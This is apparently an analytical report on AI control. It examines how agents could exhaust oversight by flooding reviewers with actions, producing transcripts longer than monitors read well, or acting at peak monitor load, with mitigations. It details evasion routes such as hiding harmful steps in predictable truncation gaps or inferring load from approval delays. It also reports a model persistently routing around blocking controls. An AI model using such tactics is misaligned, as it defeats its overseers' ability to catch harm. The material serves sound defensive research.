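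With the first guard, the reviewer starts to tire after about 28 harmless actions, and after 50 the malicious action gets through 40% of the time. The second guard escalates less, so the reviewer stays fully reliable until about 100 harmless actions. The malicious action gets through 10% of the time after about 110, and by 250 the failure rate reaches the same 80% ceiling as with the first guard.

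The comparison assumes that both guards escalate the malicious action. A guard with a higher threshold will run some dangerous actions without escalating them, so an operator would have to subtract those failures from the benefit.

The numbers also rest on little data. The two escalation rates represent 37 and 11 of the 42 actions that Turan labelled safe. Some of the 42 were traps chosen to look dangerous, so a guard would probably escalate a smaller share of ordinary work. The fatigue is entirely simulated, and the curve depends on the number of reviews instead of hours, so the simulated reviewer never recovers with sleep. On the other hand, the simulated reviewer starts out perfect, unlike any real reviewer.

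Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. To estimate how much, Turan had three AI personas (a cautious one, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. All three reviewers were language models, so people might agree more or less than this.

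### How people perform

Experiments with people support the direction of Turan's curve better than its steepness. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, asked 24 people to watch a display of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key whenever a new entry matched an earlier one. They varied how often the display changed and how often a change contained a match. The average share of matches that participants caught was:

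| Share of updates with a match | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 77% |
| 5% | 89% | 56% |

A flood of harmless actions makes cases more frequent and harmful ones rarer, which corresponds to moving from the top left of this table to the bottom right. At the slower pace, rarity made almost no difference. At the faster pace, it appears to have hurt performance considerably, although the interaction narrowly missed statistical significance and each condition had only six participants.

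Performance also declined with time, but slowly. Participants caught about 80% of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last, by which time they had seen hundreds of updates. Turan assumes a reviewer who goes from perfect to nearly useless within 40 cases of reaching capacity. That decline looks steep, although approving an agent's action is a different task from matching addresses and probably a more tiring one.

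The display in this experiment set the pace, and participants had three seconds to respond. A reviewer of agent actions can usually take longer, and overload then causes a backlog instead of missed cases. Layman and Roden tested a situation closer to this, in which participants, mostly recruited from a university, judged alarms about suspicious logins at their own speed. Everyone in the main analysis saw 50 test alarms, of which half were false in one group and 86% in the other.

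The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer but did not miss significantly more attacks. Its median participant caught 86% of them, compared with 83% in the other group. The largest difference was in precision, the share of escalated alarms that were genuine, which fell from 80% to 33% with more false alarms. Most of that drop comes from the lower share of genuine alarms among those reviewed. A reviewer who catches 83% of genuine alarms and wrongly escalates a fifth of the false ones would have a precision of about 80% with the mix that had fewer false alarms and 40% with the other. Because both groups saw the same number of alarms and finished within an hour, the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who face hundreds of alarms every day.

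### Why people miss rare targets

Genuine cases among an agent's escalations may be much rarer than one in seven. Psychologists have studied rare targets mainly through visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. Experience does not seem to remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

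Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People demanded more evidence before they reported a target, and so became more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably decline. The shift in how much evidence they demanded was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies showed bigger effects, so some weaker results may have gone unpublished.

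The shift was also larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of agent actions seldom learn so quickly whether they were right, so laboratory results may overstate their shift. Lapses of attention probably also contribute to misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

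Attempts to reduce these misses have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts with many targets and giving feedback during them, and it also increased false alarms. The equivalent for agent oversight would be to plant known harmful actions in the review queue. That would take up reviewing time, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each case.

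### How developers handle approvals

Developers who use coding agents are the most frequent reviewers of agents' actions, since these agents usually ask permission before certain steps. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 such developers. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care in reviewing code did not reliably carry over to approving actions. And 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

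Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers who gave their agents the most freedom also tended to check approval requests least. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, and the survey cannot separate fatigue from trust or indifference.

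*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come less from growing trust than from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. A refusal can therefore lead to more requests, which makes careful reviewing more work than approving everything.

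Many users stop reviewing altogether when the alternative is to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the user had set the agent to run every action without asking. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough to judge the action, for example because it showed a short command that ran a script whose contents the user could not see. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how risky automatic approval is overall.

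Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise an automated system not only get tired but also get less practice at the work itself, and so gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. They call for rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and designing interfaces that make them stop and think at important points. Their position paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation, but if they are right, an operator can't assume that a reviewer's capacity will stay the same from year to year, even with regular rest.

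### Crying wolf without lying

Alarms can also lose their value even when the reviewer never tires. Takáts (2006) modeled this for money laundering in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. If the government later prosecutes a transaction that a bank did not report, it can fine the bank, but it does not fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

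In the model, a bank that examines a transaction gets a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is often right but never certain, and the bank cannot convey its full knowledge of the case in a short report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one. Filing costs the bank *c*. Not filing costs it the fine *F*, multiplied by the probability *β* that the transaction is laundering and the probability *I* that the government finds out. The bank therefore files whenever:

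*β* × *I* × *F* > *c*

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The probability of laundering is 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, it reports about 11% of transactions, and each report raises the government's estimate of the probability of laundering from 1% to 8.3%. If the bank reports everything, a report leaves the estimate at 1%, so the government learns no more than it would without reports.

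The size of the fine determines which of these happens. With a filing cost of $100 and a 10% chance of discovery, the bank reports even low-signal transactions once the fine exceeds about $890,000. Takáts cites a $50 million fine for one bank, AmSouth. Although no one in the model wants to deceive the government, the bank reports even slight suspicions because it can be fined for a missed case but not for a false alarm.

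Takáts's first remedy is a lower fine, though if it is too low, the bank will stop examining transactions. If filing a report costs little compared with examining a transaction, any fine large enough to make the bank examine transactions also makes it report all of them. Takáts therefore proposes charging the bank a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. A third proposal is to exempt banks that report well from fines for a period. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more and the bank will already have more reason to report.

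The American data loosely fit the theory, though Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In Italy, however, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. Pressure to report can evidently bring in useful information before the volume of reports starts to dilute it.

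If an operator penalises a monitor for every miss but ignores its false alarms, whoever tunes the monitor will keep lowering the alert threshold, and the human reviewer will learn less from each additional alert. Similarly, an agent penalised only for acting without permission has a reason to ask about everything. The operator could counter this by charging for or capping how much an agent sends for review.

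Unlike the banks in the model, monitors can attach a score to each alert, so reviewers can start with the highest scores. But this works only if the scores distinguish between cases, and several monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested gave their top score to many harmless transcripts.

### How conspicuous a flood is

One objection is that a flood of actions is easy to notice. Counting actions takes almost no compute, and an operator who sees 160 a minute instead of 60 can tell that something has changed without reading any of them. An agent that tries to hide a harmful step among many harmless ones would then attract the attention it needs to avoid. If the objection holds, premise 2 is true but of little use to the agent.

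This objection is largely right about the total load on a monitor, since the operator can watch the backlog and set an alert on it. But an alert alone does not reduce the load. If staff take 30 minutes to respond, the surge in the backlog example is over by then and 1,800 actions are waiting. American regulators had far longer to respond to a surge in bank reports. By 2005 the agency that receives the reports had publicly warned that banks were filing them regardless of suspicion and that law enforcement would suffer, yet Takáts notes that the growth in filings sped up in the first half of that year. The banks still had the same reasons to file. An alert on volume needs some automatic limit attached to it.

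The objection is much weaker for a single agent, because honest workloads vary widely. An alarm set at the 90th percentile of daily inference use among OpenAI's researchers would go off for a tenth of them even if every agent behaved perfectly, and a typical researcher's agents could increase their activity more than tenfold without triggering it. OpenAI's figures measure spending by person, so they are only a rough guide to how much individual agents vary. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers reported often hitting usage limits before finishing a task, which suggests that ordinary work regularly reaches the limits providers set.

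A volume alarm therefore has a base-rate problem of its own. If 1,000 agents are running and 5% are unusually busy for legitimate reasons that day, the operator gets 50 alarms, of which perhaps one, if any, deserves concern. That is still far better than 1,000 false alarms about individual actions. Someone can often settle a volume alarm by asking the user what the agent is working on, without reading the transcript. Comparing each agent with its own past would further reduce the number of alarms, though a search for an intermittent fault can make a quiet agent busy within minutes.

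Human reviewers are the hardest part to protect in this way, because a modest increase in work can overload them. In the experiment by Sawyer and colleagues, doubling the pace cut the average detection rate from 89% to 66%. A doubling would be hard to notice, because honest users already differ from one another by ten times or more. An agent can also add to the reviewers' load without taking more actions, if more of its actions look doubtful.

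An operator can also count escalations, but these counts vary as much as action counts do. In tests by Fayyazi and colleagues, one agent generated about 34 times as many approval requests per authorised task as another. If a single threshold is high enough for the busier agent, the quieter one could send 30 times its usual number of requests without triggering it. Separate baselines for each model would solve this, except when a model is new and the operator does not yet know what is normal for it.

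## Transcripts longer than the monitor can read

An agent can overload its monitor without taking more actions than planned, because a single command can print more text than a hundred ordinary steps. The second premise, that the agent determines how much there is to review, therefore applies to transcript length as well as the number of actions. The damage depends on which of the monitor's limits the transcript reaches.

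### Window, cap and accuracy

A monitor with a 200,000-token context window cannot read a 500,000-token transcript at once, however much the operator spends. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) reports that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely contain transcripts longer than 100,000.

An operator can also set a lower limit to save money. If the monitor can read a million tokens but the operator caps it at 200,000, the rest goes unread, as it would with a smaller window, but the operator can raise the cap at any time. Some caps limit what a model writes, and their effects can look like poor accuracy. *Role-guided Speaker Deletion Verification in Clinical Psychiatry Speech Recordings* (2026) reports that two models checking recordings for missed deletions found far fewer of them when given the full transcript, and traces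 the drop to a limit on output length.

Finally, a monitor can become less accurate as a transcript grows, even when the transcript fits in its context window. Logs can show that a monitor hit its window or its cap, but not that it lost accuracy, because it still returns a verdict as usual. To detect the loss, the operator has to test the monitor on long transcripts with known answers.

### How accuracy falls with length

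Martin and Roger ran such a test on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They added 800,000 tokens of harmless activity to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. The models missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. At those ratios, a monitor that misses 2% of dangerous actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% in long ones.

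Operators can recover some of the lost accuracy. According to *Classifier Context Rot*, more reasoning usually helped, as did asking the monitor for verdicts at several points in the session, while a dangerous action was still recent. Both use more compute, so a long transcript strains the review budget even when it fits in the context window. Reminders after each tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtler ones. Training a model on long monitoring tasks mainly helped with attacks very similar to those in the training data. All the attacks tested took up only a short part of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect an attack spread over the whole session to be even harder for monitors to spot.

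Length can also make a monitor too suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) lengthened transcripts of an agent making bank transfers and compared harmful versions with nearly identical harmless ones. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes gave the harmless versions higher suspicion scores than the harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the average difference in scores almost disappeared above 50,000 tokens, well within the model's context window. The test used only 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position, all from one scenario. Still, a monitor that fails this way misses attacks and adds false alarms to the reviewers' workload.

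Performance also declines with input length on other tasks, but by very different amounts. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores averaged 24.3% lower across the full range than on inputs up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least (8.5%) and GLM-4.7 without reasoning the most (60.5%). These scores average over all the lengths in a range, so they probably understate the drop at a million tokens. Retrieval, the task most like finding one harmful step in a long session, was among the worst affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50, while its score for learning from examples in the input stayed at 98.

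Accuracy also drops at lengths that coding agents easily reach. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all but one were less accurate at the longer length. The exception scored below 30% at both lengths. Better search would not entirely solve the problem, because *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell even when models could retrieve everything relevant and the input contained no distractions.

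An operator can't infer a monitor's accuracy on long sessions from its accuracy on short ones. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. General benchmarks aren't a reliable guide either. Opus 4.6 held up best of the 26 models in *ATLAS*, but it was one of the three that missed more dangerous actions in Martin and Roger's test.

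### Why the monitor needs more than the latest action

A per-message monitor would avoid most of these problems, but it catches fewer attacks than a cumulative monitor because it lacks context. Pramod and colleagues also tested an extracting monitor, which uses two model calls. The first call reads the transcript so far and picks out at least five quotations that bear on how suspicious the agent is. The second produces the score using only those quotations and the user's first message.

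With Gemma 4 as the monitor model and at most 10% of harmless transcripts flagged, the results were:

| Monitor | Split-up attacks caught | First flag inside the harm window | Planted instructions caught | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-message | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Cumulative, judging actions | 94% | 43% | over 99% | 95% |
| Extracting | 93% | 50% | over 99% | 90% |

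The extracting monitor did about as well as the cumulative one, even though its second call did not include the transcript. Its timing was somewhat better on split-up attacks and somewhat worse on planted instructions. The timing figures are optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data. With separately chosen thresholds, Gemma's figures for split-up attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The transcripts were also short, so the comparison shows the value of context but not how any of these designs would perform on 500,000 tokens.

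OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from experience, and in July 2026 it explained why it had begun to monitor whole trajectories. Many of the existing controls judged individual actions, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. A new long-running model was more persistent than its predecessors. When a control stopped it, it sometimes tried other routes that a review of single actions could miss. OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt the safeguards.

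The new monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The pause also stops the transcript from growing while the user reads. However, the user deciding whether to continue wants the task finished, and many developers already approve agents' actions without looking closely.

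OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gave no detection rates, and in the replays the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement what the monitor does when a trajectory exceeds its context window.

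### Handling a transcript that does not fit

An operator whose monitor needs context but cannot read the whole transcript at once has several options:

| Method | Cost | Guaranteed reading | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the transcript | At most one full window or cap | Only the part kept | Everything in the part cut |
| Summarise it | One full reading, plus a short one for each check | Every token, by the summariser | Details missing from the summary |
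| Read overlapping pieces and carry notes forward | One full reading, plus overlaps and notes | Every token, by the monitor | Links between distant pieces |
| Extract passages with a model | One full reading, plus the passages | Every token, by the extractor | Passages it fails to select |
| Extract passages by keyword search | Very little, plus the passages | Only the matching passages | Everything the search does not match |
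| Refuse to continue the session | The agent's remaining work | Everything up to the limit | The rest of the task |

Cutting the transcript takes the least work to set up. The software that Huang and colleagues used for their tests removes the middle of any input that exceeds a model's window. That is reasonable in a benchmark, which measures what a model can do within its limits. In a monitor, a fixed rule like this leaves an unread gap in a predictable place, and the gap can be any size. This helps make true premise 4, that the agent can place a harmful step among the unreviewed ones.

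Summarising saves compute when the operator wants to check the same transcript more than once. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) used one model to turn each transcript into a "ledger", a factual record of what the agent did, without knowing which rules would later apply. A second model then checked each rule against the ledger alone. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents pursue a hidden side task, one check took 34,000 tokens with a ledger and 30,100 without. Eight separate checks took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without. Ledgers therefore save tokens from the second check on, but would not help a monitor that gives a single verdict to use fewer tokens.

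The ledgers could often replace the transcript. On eight sets of rules, a model reading prose ledgers was at least about as accurate as the same model reading full transcripts, and on four of them it was significantly more accurate. Adding the full log of actions back to the ledger lowered accuracy on two sets, which again suggests that length itself reduces accuracy.

But even the prose ledgers recorded the recipient, amount or file together with the action in only 71% of the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues audited. The ledgers did worst when the evidence lay in long file contents and command outputs. A model monitoring agents that operate a computer had an AUC of 0.770 when it read ledgers and 0.896 when it read the full transcripts. No later check can recover a fact missing from the ledger, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise keeping the original transcripts. They did not test agents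 that try to make the summariser leave things out.

The summariser's context window is also limited, so it has to read a very long transcript in pieces. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a hierarchical monitor, which scores and summarises each segment, then merges the summaries into one with a new score. A monitor that reads segments separately can process them in parallel, but it may miss a pattern if each part looks innocent in its own segment. If it instead carries notes forward, it keeps some memory of earlier segments, but it must read them in order and may not have noted a detail that only later turns out to matter.

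A monitor can split a long transcript using methods developed for summarising meetings. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) keeps each speaker's turn whole where possible, shows the model the previous piece and stores facts from all the pieces together. A monitor could likewise keep each tool call with its result. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) argues that splitting helps most with tasks that don't require combining information from the whole input. Splitting should therefore work better for spotting one dangerous command than for recognising a plan spread over several days.

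The extractor in Pramod and colleagues' monitor reads the whole transcript so far, so it reads as much text as a cumulative monitor and is limited by the same context window. This design saves compute mainly when the operator wants several scores and would otherwise have to process the full input for each one. It also needs a safe default for when the extractor returns no quotations. In that case, the monitor gave the message the lowest suspicion score, so an extractor failure would look the same as harmless behaviour.

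Keyword search saves far more because no model reads the full text. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), models had to locate known sentences in a long transcript. Searching first for likely passages cut the input by about 99%, raised accuracy and reduced the cost per correct answer from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. But the search worked because the models knew the sentences in advance, and a monitor often doesn't know what a harmful action will look like. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026), which trains models to manage their own context, offers both keyword search and a linear scan of the full text. A monitor could use search to investigate a particular suspicion, but it would need the scan to be sure it had read everything.

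Ending a session limits the transcript's length without using any monitor tokens. But the user can usually start a new session, and the monitor will miss the connection between the two unless it also receives notes from the first.

### Reading every token once

While using these methods, the operator can still require, as a minimum, that something the agent does not control reads every token of the transcript at least once. The reader could be a language model, a probe or a simple script. Reading the agent's summary of its earlier work does not count, so the monitor must read the original text before or after the agent compresses it. The requirement also has to cover tool results. In the computer-use transcripts that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, file contents and command outputs made up 14,000 to 15,000 of an average 16,800 tokens.

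Suppose a transcript has a million tokens, and the monitor reads it in pieces of 100,000. Each piece after the first begins with the last 10,000 tokens of the previous one, so the monitor sees most actions near a boundary whole. It also carries forward 2,000 tokens of notes. The first piece covers 100,000 tokens and each later piece adds 90,000, so the monitor needs 11 pieces. It reads:

- 1,000,000 tokens of transcript
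- 100,000 tokens of overlap (10 × 10,000)
- 20,000 tokens of notes (10 × 2,000)

The monitor reads 1.12 million tokens in total, 12% more than in a single reading. It also uses 20,000 tokens to write the notes and a few more for instructions and verdicts. With a daily budget of 100 million tokens, the operator could guarantee a full reading of about 89 such sessions a day. A cumulative monitor that reread everything after each 100,000 tokens would read 5.5 million tokens per session and need a context window of a million tokens.

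Agents can still add to the monitor's load under the guarantee, but the increase is predictable because a transcript twice as long takes about twice as much reading. If they produce more than the budget covers, the operator can keep the guarantee only by limiting their output or adding capacity.

The guarantee also does not mean that the monitor will notice anything, since the monitors in Martin and Roger's test received every token too. Shorter pieces should help with accuracy, but they give the monitor more to read. With pieces of 20,000 tokens and the same overlap and notes, it would need 99 pieces and read 2.18 million tokens. More pieces also create more chances for a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless sessions with 11 pieces and 63% with 99. Operators therefore have to weigh accuracy against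 both monitor tokens and reviewers' time when they choose a piece length.

### Larger context windows

Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to a million or more, which reduces the need to cut or split transcripts and lets a monitor compare steps that are far apart. Accuracy over long inputs may also improve. The small loss for Opus 4.6 in *ATLAS* shows that accuracy need not fall steeply, and Martin and Roger think better training could make monitors more reliable. Successors to the models they tested may already do better.

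A larger context window lets a monitor read longer transcripts, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to read them. Reading a million tokens takes at least ten times as much compute as reading 100,000, and if the monitor rereads the transcript for every verdict, the total grows with the square of the transcript's length. Models can also use long inputs poorly even when they fit in the window. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested models on questions that require analysing a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80 at 128,000 tokens and 51 at a million, and it was by far the best of the three models tested at the longer length. Collections of 4 and 10 million tokens exceeded the models' limits, so those tests had to use search or memory systems.

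Agents' transcripts can also grow faster than context windows. When an agent's context fills up, its software can compress the earlier part and continue, so the model's window doesn't limit the length of a session. The monitor cannot rely on compression in the same way, because the compressed version may omit what it needs to find. An agent that fills a million-token window ten times leaves a record of up to ten million tokens, which a monitor with the same window has to read in pieces.

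## Harmful steps at times of peak load

An agent can benefit from an overloaded monitor without adding to the load. If other agents are keeping a shared monitor busy, a harmful step waits longer for review and may take effect in the meantime. This is a version of premise 4, that the agent can place a harmful step among the unreviewed ones, except that the agent chooses when to act instead of where in the transcript to put the step. It still fits the definition of exhaustion, because waiting time is part of the review budget and "the agent" covers everything that draws on that budget. But the group causes the shortage, and the agent that does the harm may have produced no more than its normal share of the work.

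### How delay depends on utilisation

Utilisation is the rate at which review work arrives divided by the rate at which the monitor can do it. A monitor that takes 2 seconds per review can do 30 a minute, so its utilisation is 90% when 27 actions a minute arrive. In the standard model of a single queue:

mean time to a verdict = review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

This time includes both the wait and the review itself. For a 2-second review:

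| Utilisation | One monitor | Ten monitors sharing one queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 90% | 20 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 99% | 200 seconds | 21 seconds |

When a monitor is at 90% utilisation, 10% more traffic raises utilisation to 99% and makes the mean delay ten times as long. At 50%, the same increase adds less than half a second. Actions arrive unevenly, and the monitor has only its spare capacity to clear the backlog after a cluster of them. That spare capacity is a fiftieth as large at 99% utilisation as at 50%. Ten monitors sharing a queue have much shorter delays, because even when all ten are busy, one of them finishes a review every 0.2 seconds on average. But their delays also rise steeply near full utilisation.

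The formula assumes that actions arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It also assumes that a single monitor reviews actions in the order they arrive, that the queue can grow without limit, and that the load lasts long enough for the average to settle. Real agents often make many calls in a burst, which breaks the first assumption and lengthens delays. Delays are shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly 2 seconds, the mean delay at 90% load would be 11 seconds instead of 20.

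The last assumption matters most at very high utilisation. At 90%, the mean delay settles within about 15 minutes, but at 99% it takes on the order of a day, so a two-hour peak at 99% would produce a mean delay well below 200 seconds. At 100% or more, the mean delay never settles, and the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts, as it does when an agent's own volume causes the surge.

### The harm window

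Whether a delay of 20 or 200 seconds matters depends on how quickly the agent can complete the harm. Pramod and colleagues measured the harm window, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the harm, in 1,059 transcripts with split-up requests and 1,881 with planted instructions. The median window was 10 messages for split-up requests and two for planted instructions. The longest window for split-up requests was 60 messages, while none for planted instructions exceeded three.

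In one example, a user splits a phishing scheme across 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts the phishing email at message 14, but an unsent draft does no harm, so the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending it. The window closes at message 68, when the agent emails stolen financial data to the attacker. A flag at message 60 would count as timely, even though the phishing emails went out at message 32 and the agent had logged in as an employee by message 51. The window therefore overstates how long the monitor has to prevent all the harm. Its length is also approximate. AI raters decided where the windows opened in the split-up attacks, and two different models chose the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

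Pramod and colleagues measured windows in messages, so comparing them with delays requires assuming a speed. Suppose a complete step takes 6 seconds, close to the 5.8 seconds that the fastest agent's turn took in tests by Fayyazi and colleagues. A two-message window then lasts about one step, or 6 seconds. A ten-message window lasts about two and a half steps, or 15 seconds, if no person has to type the requests in between.

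In the single-queue model, the chance that a verdict takes longer than *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the mean time to a verdict. If the monitor receives the first harmful message at once and recognises it, the share of verdicts that arrive after the harm is complete is:

| Harm window | 50% utilisation | 90% utilisation | 99% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 22% | 74% | 97% |
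| 15 seconds | 2% | 47% | 93% |
| 10 minutes | almost 0% | almost 0% | 5% |

Load matters most for harms that take longer than a review by an idle monitor but less time than a review by a busy one. A harm that takes ten minutes gives even a heavily loaded monitor time to respond. But the text monitor that Fayyazi and colleagues timed needed 33 seconds to reach a verdict when idle, so a 15-second harm would be complete before the verdict regardless of load.

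With synchronous review, each action waits for the monitor's verdict, so load only delays the agent unless the operator skips reviews under load or lets actions proceed after a time limit. With a 30-second limit, fewer than 0.1% of actions would proceed without a verdict at 50% utilisation, but 22% would at 90%, assuming the monitor still completes the late reviews afterwards.

### How scarce and uneven capacity was in 2026

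Monitors run on the same kinds of chips as agents, and in 2026 those chips were often in short supply. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, puts the uptime of Anthropic's Claude API at 98.95% over the 90 days to 8 April. That is almost 23 hours of downtime, compared with the 13 minutes allowed under the 99.99% standard of established cloud providers. Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. In April, GitHub announced new limits for its Copilot coding tool, citing high concurrency (many users working at once) among its reasons.

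Demand also varied by the hour. In the second half of March, Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled many users' limits outside peak hours, defined as 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays. On 26 March, Anthropic also made users' session limits run out faster during peak hours. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reports that this affected about 7% of users. *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* explains that in May, after securing more computing capacity, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers to its coding tool.

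Instead of limiting use, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has charged double during seven peak hours a day since 16 August, according to Subscription Insider's *DeepSeek Introduces Surge-Style Pricing for AI Usage* (2026). The Next Web (2026) attributes the surcharge to a shortage of GPUs when many users call the service at once. DeepSeek later extended the off-peak rate to weekends. The Standard reports that the company expects this to help balance its computing load.

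These figures describe customer traffic, and a developer may well shield its own monitors from it. An operator who rents the monitor model through a public API is much more exposed. Outages add a further risk if the agent and the monitor depend on different providers, because the monitor can then stop while the agent continues. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that Anthropic's services failed twice on Friday 13 November, for a total of about four and a half hours. The second outage began just after 8 a.m. Eastern Time, at the start of the peak hours that Anthropic had identified in March, but Anthropic has not attributed either outage to load.

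### What the agent would have to know

To exploit a peak deliberately, an agent would need to know that its monitor is busy, that the delay will last until the harm is done, and that nobody will undo the harm afterwards. It could learn some of this during ordinary operation.

Approval times reveal the most about how busy the monitor is. In the single-queue model, a verdict takes 20 seconds or more about 0.7% of the time at 50% utilisation and 37% of the time at 90%, so even one slow verdict is fairly strong evidence of a busy monitor. But an agent sees approval times only under synchronous review, where it can't act before the verdict. Under asynchronous review, where a delay can let harm through, it normally doesn't see when the monitor finishes. An agent could both detect a busy monitor and take advantage of it if the operator lets actions through after a time limit, or if one monitor handles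 both kinds of review.

Rate-limit errors are more ambiguous. They may mean that the provider is short of capacity or only that the user has reached a personal quota, and neither is good evidence of the load on a monitor that runs on separate hardware. The time of day is also weak evidence. Providers publish their peak hours, and an agent can usually find out the time, but those hours reflect demand from all customers combined. A company's internal agents may be busiest at night, when staff leave them to run long jobs. If the monitor is instead slowest during working hours, its delays come when human reviewers are easiest to reach and most likely to respond to its alerts.

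An agent might also behave worse at peak times without knowing anything about load. Training that penalises detected misbehaviour could favour misbehaviour at busy times if the monitor catches less then, just as it could favour long transcripts. The model could learn this without any concept of a monitor, by responding to something in its input that correlates with load, such as a timestamp or slow tool responses. OpenAI's practice of leaving the reward unchanged after a flag would remove this incentive too.

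### Deliberate timing and coincidence

Most harmful steps will fall in busy periods because most steps do. If 60% of all agent actions occur at peak times, about 60% of accidental harmful ones should too. The operator therefore has to compare the share of harmful steps that occur at the peak with the share of all steps that do. Ten incidents are too few for this comparison, because eight or more of them would fall at the peak 17% of the time by chance. If 80 of 100 incidents fell at the peak, that would be very hard to explain as chance.

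Even a real excess of harmful steps at peak load wouldn't prove intent. Timeouts are more common when systems are busy, and an agent that can't complete a task in the usual way may try an unauthorised method. Better evidence would be agent reasoning that mentions the monitor's load, or an experiment that varies the apparent load while keeping the task the same.

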